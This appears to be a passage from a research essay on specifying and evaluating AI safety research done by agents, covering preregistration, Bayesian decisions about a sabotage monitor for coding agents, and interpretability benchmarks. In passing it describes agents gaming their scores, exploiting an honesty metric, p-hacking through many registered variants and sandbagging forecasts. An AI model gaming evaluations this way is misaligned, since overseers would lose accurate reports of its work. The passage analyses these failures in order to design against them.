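The string serves as the explanation. "Fast" and "short" mean that the running time and the string's length grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size.

In May 2025 UK AISI listed settling this conjecture among the theoretical problems it would like to see solved. The conjecture is a much better target than "networks have explanations" because a proof would leave little to argue about. But an agent trying to refute it should know that an outright refutation would also settle whether NP equals coNP, a famous open question in complexity theory. If every special circuit had an ordinary short proof that it was special, a program that checked such proofs would satisfy the conjecture, so a refutation would show that some special circuits have no such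 proof. A refutation that relies on standard unproven assumptions is a more realistic aim, and the specification should include whether that counts.

The formal statement leaves out much of the original hope. The string need not resemble what a person would call an explanation, and the conjecture covers only whether it exists, not how to find it. The conjecture also concerns circuits with one artificial property, while the behaviours that matter in a trained network are messy and often only approximate. ARC could still learn a lot from the answer. If the conjecture is false even in this clean setting, the hope for networks looks much weaker, while a proof would remove only one reason for doubt.

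### Meeting every condition and missing the concern

A sceptic can point to the rock, which scores highly on a measure proven to have three desirable properties. MASK has a similar gap. A model that answered neutral questions inconsistently would have no beliefs under MASK's definition, so it could never lie and would get a perfect honesty score. An agent rewarded for that score alone might discover this quickly. MASK also reports how often a model is honest and how often it evades or has no belief, so anyone who checked those figures would notice the problem.

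One could respond to each failure by adding a condition to the definition. MASK's rule could require a minimum share of consistent beliefs, and MEG's could require that a goal still predict behaviour when the environment changes. Work on goal-directedness developed partly in this way. MacDermott and colleagues noticed that Kenton and colleagues' conclusion about a system depended on how one diagrammed it, and they designed a measure that avoids that dependence.

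The fix for that problem mishandled the rock, which the older definition had handled correctly. So a list of conditions leads to reliable progress only if someone tests every new definition against all the old cases, as programmers rerun old tests after changing a program. An agent can repeat these checks with little effort, at least where the verdict can be calculated.

The reply also depends on somebody noticing the failure. People who read a definition of deception can usually tell if it wrongly includes an actor on a stage. They may not think of the case that a capable model will later exploit, and a definition that an agent has adjusted to fit forty listed cases may do badly on the next one. The task writer can ask people who did not write the conditions to supply more cases, and hide these from the agent. If the definition fails on them, the list was too short. Passing is some evidence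 that it captures the intended concept, though the hidden cases also come from people, and everyone involved may have overlooked the same thing.

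## Experiments stated as predictions

An experimenter can fit a hypothesis to the results, much as an agent can fit a definition to the cases it has seen. The usual precaution is preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data.

A registered plan fixes the hypothesis, the analysis and the stopping point in advance, so that readers can tell a prediction from a pattern noticed later. Suppose a team tests whether a training method makes a model less deceptive, and the method does nothing. The team could compare the models on all the questions, on the hard ones only, or after dropping garbled answers. If it tries 20 independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 64% chance that at least one looks significant. It could also keep collecting data until the result is significant. Checking after each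 of ten equal batches raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 19%. Or it could notice that deception fell on questions about money, and write the paper as though it had predicted this. The team could do any of this without being dishonest, because each choice can seem reasonable at the time.

Preregistration doesn't oblige anyone to publish a disappointing result. With a registered report, a journal reviews the plan before the study begins and promises to publish the outcome, whatever it is, if the researchers follow the plan. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) notes that researchers may still deviate from the plan if they disclose it, and that reviewers may catch a design flaw before an expensive run.

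### Registered reports in psychology and machine learning

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. They think a plausible cause is that registered reports have less selective publication, fewer false positives, or both. The gap doesn't show how many of the ordinary results are wrong, since researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt. But replication results are also consistent with their explanation. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, cites a 2015 project in which 97% of the original studies had significant results and only 36% of the replications did.

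Machine learning has tried the format on a small scale. *The pre-registration experiment* (Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues, 2020) was a pilot at the NeurIPS conference in which reviewers judged proposals without results and the authors ran the experiments afterwards. PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* contains 23 finished papers, though one of the workshop's eight contributed talks has no paper there. The 2021 workshop went less well. It accepted ten proposals and gave the authors about six months to submit results, according to its website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, but only three papers appear in dblp's *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* (2021).

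It is unclear what happened to the other seven. One possible explanation is that a convincing negative result takes a lot of work. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) describes a hypothetical researcher who registers the hypothesis that a certain component helps a model, then gets negative first results. She would need many more experiments to show firmly that the component doesn't help. An agent can run those experiments without losing interest, and a task specification can require a report whatever the result.

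### Attaching a decision to each result

Safety teams often run experiments to decide what to do next. A decision-relevant prediction is a forecast of the result, written down before the experiment, along with the decision each possible result would lead to. The following invented example concerns a monitor, a model that watches a coding agent for sabotage.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The monitor is unreliable, meaning that it misses more than 10% of sabotage attempts. |
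| Probability beforehand | 30% |
| Test and analysis | Plant 50 sabotage attempts in ordinary work. Flag the monitor if it misses six or more. Run the test once and count every attempt. |
| Accuracy of the test | It flags 80% of unreliable monitors and 20% of reliable ones. |
| Predicted result | A 38% chance of a flag |
| Decision | Replace the monitor if the probability that it is unreliable rises above 50%. Otherwise keep it. |

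The test would have about this accuracy if unreliable monitors typically missed 15% of attempts and reliable ones 8%. The predicted result follows from the other entries, since 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the monitor is unreliable after each result:

$$P(\text{unreliable} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.38} \approx 63\%$$

$$P(\text{unreliable} \mid \text{no flag}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.62} \approx 10\%$$

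With a threshold of 50%, the test can change the decision, because a flag raises the estimate from 30% to 63%. With a threshold of 70%, the team would keep the monitor whatever the result, so it has no reason to run this test to make that decision. A test that flagged only 14% of reliable monitors would be worth considering, because a flag would then raise the estimate to 71%.

The threshold depends on how much harm each mistake does. If replacing the monitor takes five weeks of work and keeping an unreliable one does as much harm as losing ten, the team should replace it when the chance that it is unreliable is above 50%. Without the test, that chance is 30%, so the team keeps the monitor and expects to lose three weeks. With the test, the team replaces the monitor 38% of the time, which takes 1.9 weeks on average, and keeps an unreliable one 6% of the time, which adds an average loss of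 0.6 weeks. The total is 2.5 weeks, so the test saves half a week. If it takes a week to build, the team should skip it even though it could change the decision.

These calculations are only as good as their inputs. The 30% is a judgement, and the test's accuracy depends on whether planted sabotage resembles real sabotage. But a reviewer can dispute the numbers before the run, when nobody knows which side they will favour. A colleague who started at 15% would reach only 41% after a flag and would still keep the monitor, so the two colleagues could find out in advance that this test would not settle their disagreement.

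### Frozen method papers

In the August 2026 study, agents wrote short papers that the system froze before training, much like a registration. Chen and colleagues required each paper to explain why the failure arises and why the method should help, cite at least five earlier works, and give the training objective, data and settings. One monitoring model compared the text with the code and rejected the method if the code did something materially different or the text left out a detail needed to repeat the run. Approval covered only that exact code, so an agent that edited it had to apply again.

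However, the rules also barred agents from claiming any outcome, so the papers' claims are weaker than predictions. The sample paper on sycophancy proposes training a model to prefer standing by its answer over giving in when a user objects. The expected result is that the habit will carry over to new questions, but the paper doesn't say how large the effect should be or how likely it is, so almost any result would be compatible with it.

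Adding a one-line forecast, such as "60% chance of closing more than a fifth of the gap", would fix this. The study produced 1,601 methods, so a forecast for each would have been enough to show how far to trust these agents when they say that something will work. The forecasts would need to be scored separately from the methods, because an agent rewarded mainly for accurate forecasts could propose methods that it knew would fail.

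### Forecasting the results of research

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si et al., 2025) tested whether language models can predict which of two competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, performed better on a set of benchmarks. Off-the-shelf models did no better than guessing. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and given a tool for finding related papers was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

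They also compared the system with people. On 45 pairs from language research, the system was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for the majority vote of five researchers who knew the topic. The difference is only seven pairs, and the researchers spent about nine minutes on each, so the comparison is weak evidence of what experts could do with more time. It does suggest that a quick expert opinion is a poor substitute for an experiment. On unpublished projects, where the answer could not have leaked into the model's training, the system's accuracy was 63.6%.

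More recent models do better without special training, at least if they can read about earlier experiments. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 2,653 records of real experiments, such as changes to a training recipe. It had Claude Opus 5 predict how much each change would help, then compared its ranking of the changes with the true one. Across five settings, the average rank correlation (1 is a perfect ranking) was 0.51 when the model saw only a description of the setting and the change, and 0.77 when it also saw results from earlier experiments in that setting. Records from other settings helped less, raising a different average from 0.63 to 0.73.

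Extra reasoning helped much less than those records. In one setting, raising the model's reasoning effort from lowest to highest improved the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest effort raised it to 0.89. Anyone who wants agents to choose experiments well should therefore give them the numerical results of earlier attempts. However, the nine settings covered only general training, mathematics, programming and the speed of running a model. None measured safety, so nobody knows yet whether the method would work as well for deception or sabotage.

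Chen and colleagues want forecasters of this kind so that researchers can reserve long, expensive alignment experiments for the most promising ideas. Wang and colleagues found some support for this. In a search limited to 24 experiments, the best improvement found by a model that started with records from the same setting was 15.8% larger than the best found by a model that started without them.

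Choosing the idea most likely to work makes sense for raising a score, but it can be the wrong rule for learning something, because an experiment with an easily predicted result usually teaches little. In the monitor example, the two possible updated estimates average to the original 30% when weighted by the probability of each result. The same rule holds for any test. If a team is 95% sure that its monitor will pass, then passing can lower the estimate from 30% to no less than 26%. The unlikely failure could still raise it substantially, so such a test is worth running if it takes few resources or if a surprise would prevent serious harm.

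### Work that nobody can register

Exploratory work has no hypothesis to register. The agents in Anthropic's April study gamed their score in five ways the researchers had not predicted. A rule that rewarded only confirmed predictions could discourage people from looking for such surprises.

Vaccaro accepts the concern and replies that registration only requires researchers to label exploration as exploration, and that they can then register a follow-up. For example, a team that has seen agents run programs instead of judging them could predict how often this will happen in a new environment and state what rate would be enough to change the rules. Vaccaro also allows plans in stages. A team might register that it will give the model more context if accuracy in a pilot is below 20%, and switch to a harder set of questions, prepared in advance, if accuracy is above 90%.

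Others object that registration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds, since anyone can run it again. Vaccaro replies that such experiments make it easier to search for a setting that gives the desired answer. Rerunning the published version would only reproduce that answer. This seems right, but a researcher can still search first and then register the setup that worked. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to disclose their pilot tests, which relies on their honesty. With AI agents, the environment can log every run, so an agent that can't run anything outside that environment can't omit a pilot test.

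Registration may also make people more attached to their ideas. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* raises the worry that someone who has publicly defended a plan will read the results in its favour. Stating a probability reduces this risk a little, because a person who said 60% has already admitted that the idea might fail.

### Hundreds of registered variants

Registration relies on each plan taking some effort to write and carry out. An agent could write 200 plans in an hour, each testing a different hypothesis at the 5% level. If none of the effects were real, about ten tests would still come out significant, each with a genuine registration. An agent could even register opposite predictions and later point to the one that came true.

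In the monitor example, the conclusion depends heavily on how the team combines the results. Suppose an agent repeats the test with ten different wordings and the errors are independent. If the team counts a single flag as a failure, a reliable monitor fails 89% of the time and an unreliable one almost always does, so a failure raises the estimated probability that the monitor is unreliable only from 30% to 32%. If the team instead requires at least six flags out of ten, a failure raises it to 98%. The same data can lead to either estimate, so the team has to choose the rule before seeing them. In practice, ten wordings of one test share most of its flaws, so the errors would not be independent and 98% would be too high.

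Vaccaro therefore suggests registering all the variants and the rule for combining their results, such as taking the average or the worst case, and reporting every result. In a simulation, 2,430 reasonable ways of testing whether language models anchor on irrelevant numbers, as people do, gave results ranging from a strong anchoring effect to a strong effect in the opposite direction, so a single registered experiment could have produced any of these results.

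As a further safeguard, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers settle their prompts and analysis on current models, register them, and run the final test on the first suitable model released afterwards. The paper reports tests on two tasks with no real effect to find. One asked models to spot AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, and the other asked which of two days' food diaries had fewer calories. When a setup had produced a false effect on one model, the effect did not appear on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

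The diary result is less impressive than it looks, because it may show mainly that lucky results tend not to repeat. A setup counted as producing a false effect if the model chose the second day at least 53 times out of 100. If the answers were coin flips, 31% of setups would pass that mark by luck, and 69% of those would fail on the next model, which is close to the 73% that Thomas and colleagues observed. Testing on another model is still useful for catching lucky results from an agent that has tried hundreds of variants and kept the best. But the method suits only claims about models in general, such as "this kind of monitor catches sabotage", so a team deciding whether to release a particular model needs to test that model.

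## Measures of success in interpretability

A registered prediction is useful only if the experiment measures what it is meant to. This is often in doubt in interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their answers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) says that people understand a network if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve a practical goal such as controlling it better. Researchers usually break the network into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guesses.

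Explanations of a network's mechanisms are hard to test because nobody designed those mechanisms, so there is usually no known correct explanation to compare with. For example, researchers understood only in retrospect that a small network that learned to add numbers on a clock face did so with a Fourier transform. Convincing explanations have also turned out to be false. In one study that Sharkey and colleagues describe, people gave the same pattern of internal activity very different meanings depending on which texts they saw it respond to. Researchers therefore score their methods with proxies.

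### Reconstruction and sparsity

For each token (a word or part of a word), every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called activations. A single number often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites the list as a combination of entries from a large dictionary, using only a few entries at a time. The hope is that each entry, called a latent, stands for one recognisable concept. In the simplest version, the SAE turns the activations $x$ into latent strengths $h$, and those into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises

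$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error, the second is the total strength of the latents, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

Researchers have mostly compared SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations with a given number of active latents. A program can compute this without human judgment, but it doesn't require the latents to mean anything. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) points out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent at a time. Rewarding sparsity can also distort concepts. Because every pig is a mammal, an SAE can use fewer latents at once if it has one for pigs and another for all other mammals. Similarly, a latent for words starting with S might respond to 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%.

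A reconstruction can also look nearly perfect and still lose much of what the model learned. One common score, loss recovered, feeds the reconstruction back into the model and measures how much worse the model gets at predicting text:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_0 - H^*}{H_0 - H_{\text{orig}}}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's usual prediction error, $H^*$ is its error when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and $H_0$ is its error when the activations are set to zero. If these are 2.0, 2.2 and 12, zeroing the activations adds 10 to the error and the SAE recovers 9.8 of that, or 98%. But setting a layer to zero ruins the model's predictions, so even a mediocre reconstruction scores well. If lowering the error from 2.2 to 2.0 takes ten times as much training compute, the model with the reconstruction performs only as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute,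 despite the 98% score.

Those figures are invented, but real losses can be this large. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers inserted an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Much of an SAE's error is predictable from the original activations, so the SAE may be missing the same kinds of information every time.

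### Automatic scores for explanations

An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to describe, so a language model reads texts that activate a latent and writes a description. It then uses the description to predict which other texts will activate the latent, and the accuracy of these predictions is the description's score. A good score means that the description is a reliable guide to when the latent is active, but not that the network uses the latent for anything.

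In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of score on trained language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They trained SAEs on both and scored 100 latents from each SAE. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each token, and its scores were close to chance, which shows that the metric can give low scores.

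One possible reason is that text itself contains many patterns that are easy to describe. A random network still responds distinctively to the word "serendipitous", so an SAE can find a latent for that word, and the latent's description will be correct even though it doesn't reflect anything the network learned. A different measure did distinguish trained networks from random ones. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random networks they mostly still responded to one or a few.

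*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with versions partly fixed at or near their random starting values. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at detecting concepts in 21, and at editing the model's behaviour in 20. Each version had only three training runs, so the other comparisons may have missed real differences.

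Averaging the scores can also mislead, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind illustrated with an extreme case. Suppose 96,000 of an SAE's 100,000 latents each respond to one particular pair of words, and the other 4,000 do all the reconstruction in a way nobody can interpret. If the first group scores 1 and the second 0, the average is 0.96, although a typical token activates thousands of uninterpretable latents and perhaps one of the interpretable ones. Weighting each latent by how often it is active brings the average close to zero.

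### An audit of SAEBench

Because single proxies are weak, Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench, a suite of eight measures, and ran it on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Some measures test whether a single latent matches a labelled concept, or whether deleting the latents for one concept leaves others intact. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow concepts together, was slightly worse than some others at reconstruction but much better at keeping concepts separate, so anyone choosing by reconstruction alone would have rejected it.

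Some of the new measures also had problems. Chanin, who helped create the suite, audited six of its evaluations in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). One measure, targeted probe perturbation, deletes the latents for one category and checks whether this damages a classifier for that category more than classifiers for other categories. When Chanin ran it five times on the same SAE, the average score at one setting was 0.094. Two SAEs would have had to differ by at least 0.083 for a single run of each to tell them apart reliably.

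At some settings, SAEs scored lower on this measure and a related one, spurious correlation removal, the longer they trained. Chanin also tried the measures on artificial data built from 16,384 known features, where better SAEs tended to score lower on spurious correlation removal when it deleted many latents. Chanin advises against using either measure. These results weaken part of the case for Matryoshka, which had done well on both measures but also on more reliable ones.

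The audit also compared four similar Matryoshka SAEs, each trained from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Some of the most repeatable scores are therefore weak evidence of whether an SAE is useful. The most reliable of the other measures tests concept detection on 113 datasets, whereas the original version used five.

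### Whether a circuit is faithful

A circuit is a set of a network's parts and connections that together perform a task. One standard task is to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom came in, and Tom handed the keys to" with "Anna". To test a proposed circuit, researchers run the model on the sentence but replace the activity of everything outside the circuit with its activity on a different sentence. If the model still predicts "Anna", the circuit accounts for much of the behaviour.

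Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, define the faithfulness of a circuit as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the one that fits the other sentence. $N$ is the whole network, $C$ is the network with only the circuit left intact, and $\varnothing$ is the network with every part replaced. If these preferences are 4, 2 and −4 respectively, the circuit's faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75.

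Some parts of a network make the right answer less likely, so leaving them out can raise a circuit's faithfulness score above 1. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure both average faithfulness and average distance from 1, where lower is better, across a range of circuit sizes. A method that finds circuits with a faithfulness of 1.2 does better on the first measure than one that finds circuits with 0.9, but worse on the second (0.2 against 0.1). An agent told only to maximise faithfulness would prefer a circuit that outperforms the model it is supposed to explain over one that matches it.

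The result also depends on the replacement sentence. If that sentence swaps in a random name, the test shows only how the model chooses between the right name and a random one. Faithfulness measures only whether the researchers found the right parts. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks test whether a method can locate a circuit, but people still do most of the work of explaining what the circuit's parts do.

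The benchmark covers four tasks and keeps a private test set. The private set for the task with names uses names that do not appear in the public data. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a circuit they had chosen, so they could check directly whether a method found the right connections. A second part of the benchmark tests how well methods locate where a model stores a particular piece of information. A method trained with labelled examples did best on this part, and SAE latents did no better than the model's neurons.

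According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), later entrants improved on both parts, using combinations of methods to locate circuits and more flexible, nonlinear methods to locate information. But a flexible enough method might compute the answer itself instead of finding where the network stores it. The gains would be more convincing if they disappeared when the same methods were applied to a random network.

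### Success on a practical task

In 2025 Smith and colleagues at DeepMind reported a test of whether SAEs were useful for a task people already want done, detecting harmful requests, including those with jailbreaks. They mainly compared SAE-based detectors with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of the model's activations. The team trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 prompts, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks. They expected a classifier built from a few SAE latents to do well on the new prompts, because meaningful concepts should be less tied to accidental patterns in the training data.

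Classifiers built on SAE latents did worse than a linear probe, which scored over 0.999 on the new prompts, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best single latent could not fit the training data. A classifier with about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. On familiar prompts, this probe scored 0.002 lower than a probe trained on the original activations, and on new prompts it scored 0.048 lower. The information that the SAE discarded therefore hardly seemed to matter on familiar prompts, and testing only on those would have missed most of the damage.

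This comparison was somewhat unfair to SAEs, because the team had used them to discover that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and had removed such accidental differences before training the probe. The team was also no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should have won, since "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simpler methods could also find accidental patterns. A related post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that SAE-based classifiers did not consistently beat simpler ones even under difficult conditions. Smith and colleagues made basic research on SAEs a lower priority, but kept SAEs as a tool for exploring unexplained behaviour.

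### Practical goals or full understanding

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, published a list of 200 open problems in the field in 2022. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argues more broadly for choosing problems by proxy tasks that connect to a concrete safety goal and that researchers can test on today's models, instead of trying to understand a model completely. His example is Anthropic's work on a Claude model's awareness of being evaluated, where adding a fixed direction to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods.

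The best reason for this approach is that it shows researchers when they are wrong. For example, better reconstruction by SAEs looked like progress, but comparing SAEs with a simple probe on a task that mattered cast doubt on that.

The best reason to keep aiming for full understanding is that a practical task tests only for problems its author has thought of. A linear probe for harmful intent, for example, needs labelled examples, which nobody can collect for a failure they have not imagined. Sharkey and colleagues argue that networks may use concepts unfamiliar to people, which researchers can discover only by taking the networks apart. Their example is image models that recognised fish by the fingers of the people holding the fish. A probe can also show that information is present without showing whether the model uses it. But Sharkey and colleagues also want practical results, and warn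 that studying simple models for their own sake may produce findings that are true but of little use.

The practical approach is easier to hand to agents, because success means that something works. The poor results for SAEs concern one family of methods, so they don't show that full understanding is a bad aim. Supporters of full understanding could answer some of the criticism by testing whether their methods find surprises. One possible test is an auditing game, in which some researchers hide an objective in a model and others try to discover it.

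### Agents that do interpretability research

By 2026 several groups were testing how well agents do interpretability research. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a dictionary of 131,072 latents and a concept, such as Portuguese or tax filing. The agent writes texts, sees which latents respond, and submits the one it thinks best represents the concept. A separate program scores the choice on texts and prompts the agent has not seen. The program checks how strongly the chosen latent responds to the concept compared with the other latents, and whether the chosen latent ignores similar texts, such as English texts about Portuguese.

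The program also amplifies the latent, which is called steering, and checks whether the model produces more of the concept, for example by replying in Portuguese. The latent earns points for steering only if amplifying it produces more of the concept than either leaving the model unaltered or applying a random push of the same size. The random push is a control, because disturbing a model in any direction can change what it writes.

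Across ten agents and 20 concepts, the best agent scored 92.9 at separating texts with the concept from other texts, against 98.9 for expert-chosen latents. For steering, the best agent score was 31.5, against 57.8 for the experts' latents. On the first measure alone, the agents would have looked nearly as good as the experts. Some of the steering gap may come from the setup, because Tan and colleagues adjusted the steering strength for the agents' latents to limit garbled output but used fixed settings for the experts' latents.

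Using experts as the standard has problems too. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 explain the parts of circuits from six published analyses. Another model judged how well its explanations matched the published ones, and the agent seemed to do fairly well. But some of the published explanations were doubtful. One was that a particular attention head looks back at the previous token. In a test on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention from that head in only 42% of cases.

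The agent's model could also list the parts of the best-known circuit from memory, though the agent never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis. To test whether the agent used its experimental results, Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled results into the real ones. Its accuracy changed little until scrambled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply. So the agent was using the evidence to some extent. Its steady accuracy up to that point could mean that it was relying on memory, or that it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

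Agents that designed their own experiments matched the published explanations about as well as a model that interpreted a fixed set of results in one go. The score could not reward better experiments, because it compared only the final explanations.

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. The agent sorts the heads into groups by what they do, and the test checks whether heads in the same group are more interchangeable than heads in different groups. Scores can range from −1 to 1. Across the five tasks, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. But an agent could score well by reciting the published groups, and the test doesn't penalize wrong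 descriptions of correct groups.

### A specification for an interpretability task

Suppose an agent's task is to find a better way of training SAEs. The following invented specification addresses the main weaknesses of the proxies.

| Requirement | Entry |
|---|---|
| Several proxies | Measure the loss in prediction as an equivalent loss of training compute, concept detection on 113 datasets, and description scores weighted by how often each latent is active. The method must not be worse on any of them, and must be better on at least one by more than the variation between training runs. |
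| Random network | Repeat the measurements on a network with random weights. A gain that is just as large there is no evidence that the SAE found more of what the real network learned. |
| Planted features | Test the method on artificial data with known features. It must recover more of them than the existing method does. |
| A task that simpler methods fail | Find a hidden behaviour in a model without labelled examples of it. Beforehand, give a simpler method, such as searching the training data, the same amount of time. If it succeeds, choose another task. |

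Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining their measures into a single score, because the weights would be arbitrary and could hide trade-offs. Setting a minimum on each measure avoids this and still gives the agent a clear rule.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet. DeepMind's task of detecting harmful requests would not qualify, because the linear probe was already within 0.001 of a perfect score. Researchers who aim at full understanding could object that a new method may need years of work before it beats simpler ones at anything. A specification for such work could drop the practical task and rely on the planted features, as long as it includes the caveat that success would not yet show that the method is useful on a real model.

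## Recording known pitfalls and failed attempts

DeepMind reported that a simple linear probe detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did, and a team that wants to use sparse autoencoders for this can learn from that result. But most failed experiments never become public, so an agent that learns a field from its papers sees few of the methods that didn't work.

Wang (2026), in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, argues that failed routes often go unrecorded because researchers get little credit for documenting them. What they learned survives mostly as advice passed around a laboratory. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, also blame the format of papers, which tell a linear story and leave out the branches that led nowhere.

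Liu and colleagues analyzed 24,008 attempts by AI agents at RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and estimated that failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the spending. Better records could have saved only part of that, since runs also fail because the agent writes bad code or runs out of time. They also asked a model 35 questions about dead ends on these tasks. It scored 15.7% when given the code and a paper-style account of the official solution, and 81.4% when given a package that included the failed attempts. The low score is expected because the paper-style account didn't contain the answers, but most published papers also leave out this information.

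### What to write down

In Liu and colleagues' format, the entry for a dead end gives the hypothesis, how it failed and the lesson. Wang's form is more detailed, and a separate agent fills it in from the code and logs because the agent that ran the experiment might describe a clear failure as a near miss. The separate agent has to say whether the fault lay in the implementation, the method, the measurement or the hypothesis, how widely the failure applies, and whether the next agent should retry, change the method, narrow the claim or give up. It also has to suggest an alternative.

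The following record describes an invented experiment on sycophancy.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What was tried | Training a model to write down its evidence for an answer before it replies to a user who disputes the answer |
| Why it might work | The model may give in because it has lost track of its reasons. |
| Conditions | Qwen3.5-2B, 1,500 training conversations, three learning rates, 30 minutes on one graphics processor. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 did the work in September 2026. |
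| Result | The model held to a true answer 43% of the time, up from 41%, on 300 questions (95% interval for the change: −6 to +10 points). |
| How it failed | In 18 of 25 transcripts, the evidence was false or irrelevant and the model then gave in. |
| Idea or execution | Probably execution. On 50 questions, the model held to 38 true answers when the agent supplied correct evidence, and to 21 when it did not. |
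| How far the result applies | To models that cannot state correct evidence for their answers |
| What would justify another try | A model that gives correct evidence at least 80% of the time. Check this on 50 questions before training. |
| What would not | Another learning rate, since all three gave about the same result |
| Where the evidence is | Code, training logs, all 300 answers and the 25 transcripts |
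| Review | When the next model in this family comes out, or by March 2027 |

The entry on idea or execution determines how much the failure should count against the idea. Suppose that an idea has a 30% chance of being sound, and that an unsound idea never works. If the experiment was good enough to make a sound idea work 90% of the time, a failure lowers the chance to 4%. If the model was so weak that even a sound idea would have worked only 20% of the time, a failure lowers it only to 26%:

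$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.1}{0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7} \approx 4\% \qquad\qquad \frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7} \approx 26\%$$

A record that says only "no improvement" leaves the next agent unable to tell which figure applies.

### What agents record and share

Agents can record pitfalls and failed attempts with less effort than people can, because their code, output and reasoning are already text. In the weak-to-strong study, Wen and colleagues had agents post findings to a shared forum and upload copies of their code. The researchers stored both outside the agents' working environments so that no agent could delete them by accident. The logs include every negative result and every unsuccessful setting.

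Wen and colleagues tried three ways of giving agents access to each other's findings: searching a database by keyword, sending requests to a more flexible search service, and browsing local copies of all the findings. Browsing local copies worked best. Even with the flexible service, agents mostly sent keywords, so they found only what they had thought to look for. This comparison comes from development runs. Wen and colleagues give no figures for it and did not confirm it at full scale.

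Reading all the findings gets harder as they accumulate. *LabBook* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a short notebook, rewrites it as it works, and can look up the exact details of any past experiment. On a delivery-routing problem, this agent scored 0.99, compared with 0.88 for an agent that received the full history and 0.67 for one that had the notebook but couldn't look up details. Over all nine problems, supplying the full history cost more than twice as much and did no better.

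Summaries can also fail without anyone noticing at first. *Organon* (2026) describes a system whose digest of past attempts on one task copied the first line of each report. That line was always the same preamble, so the digest had no useful content until the agent fixed it.

An agent with the original logs can sometimes tell whether an attempt failed because the idea was bad or because the run went wrong. Wen and colleagues give the example of a run that scores poorly because its gradients (the signals that adjust the model during training) grew out of control. A search procedure that uses only the score might abandon the whole approach, while an agent that reads the log can fix the settings and try again.

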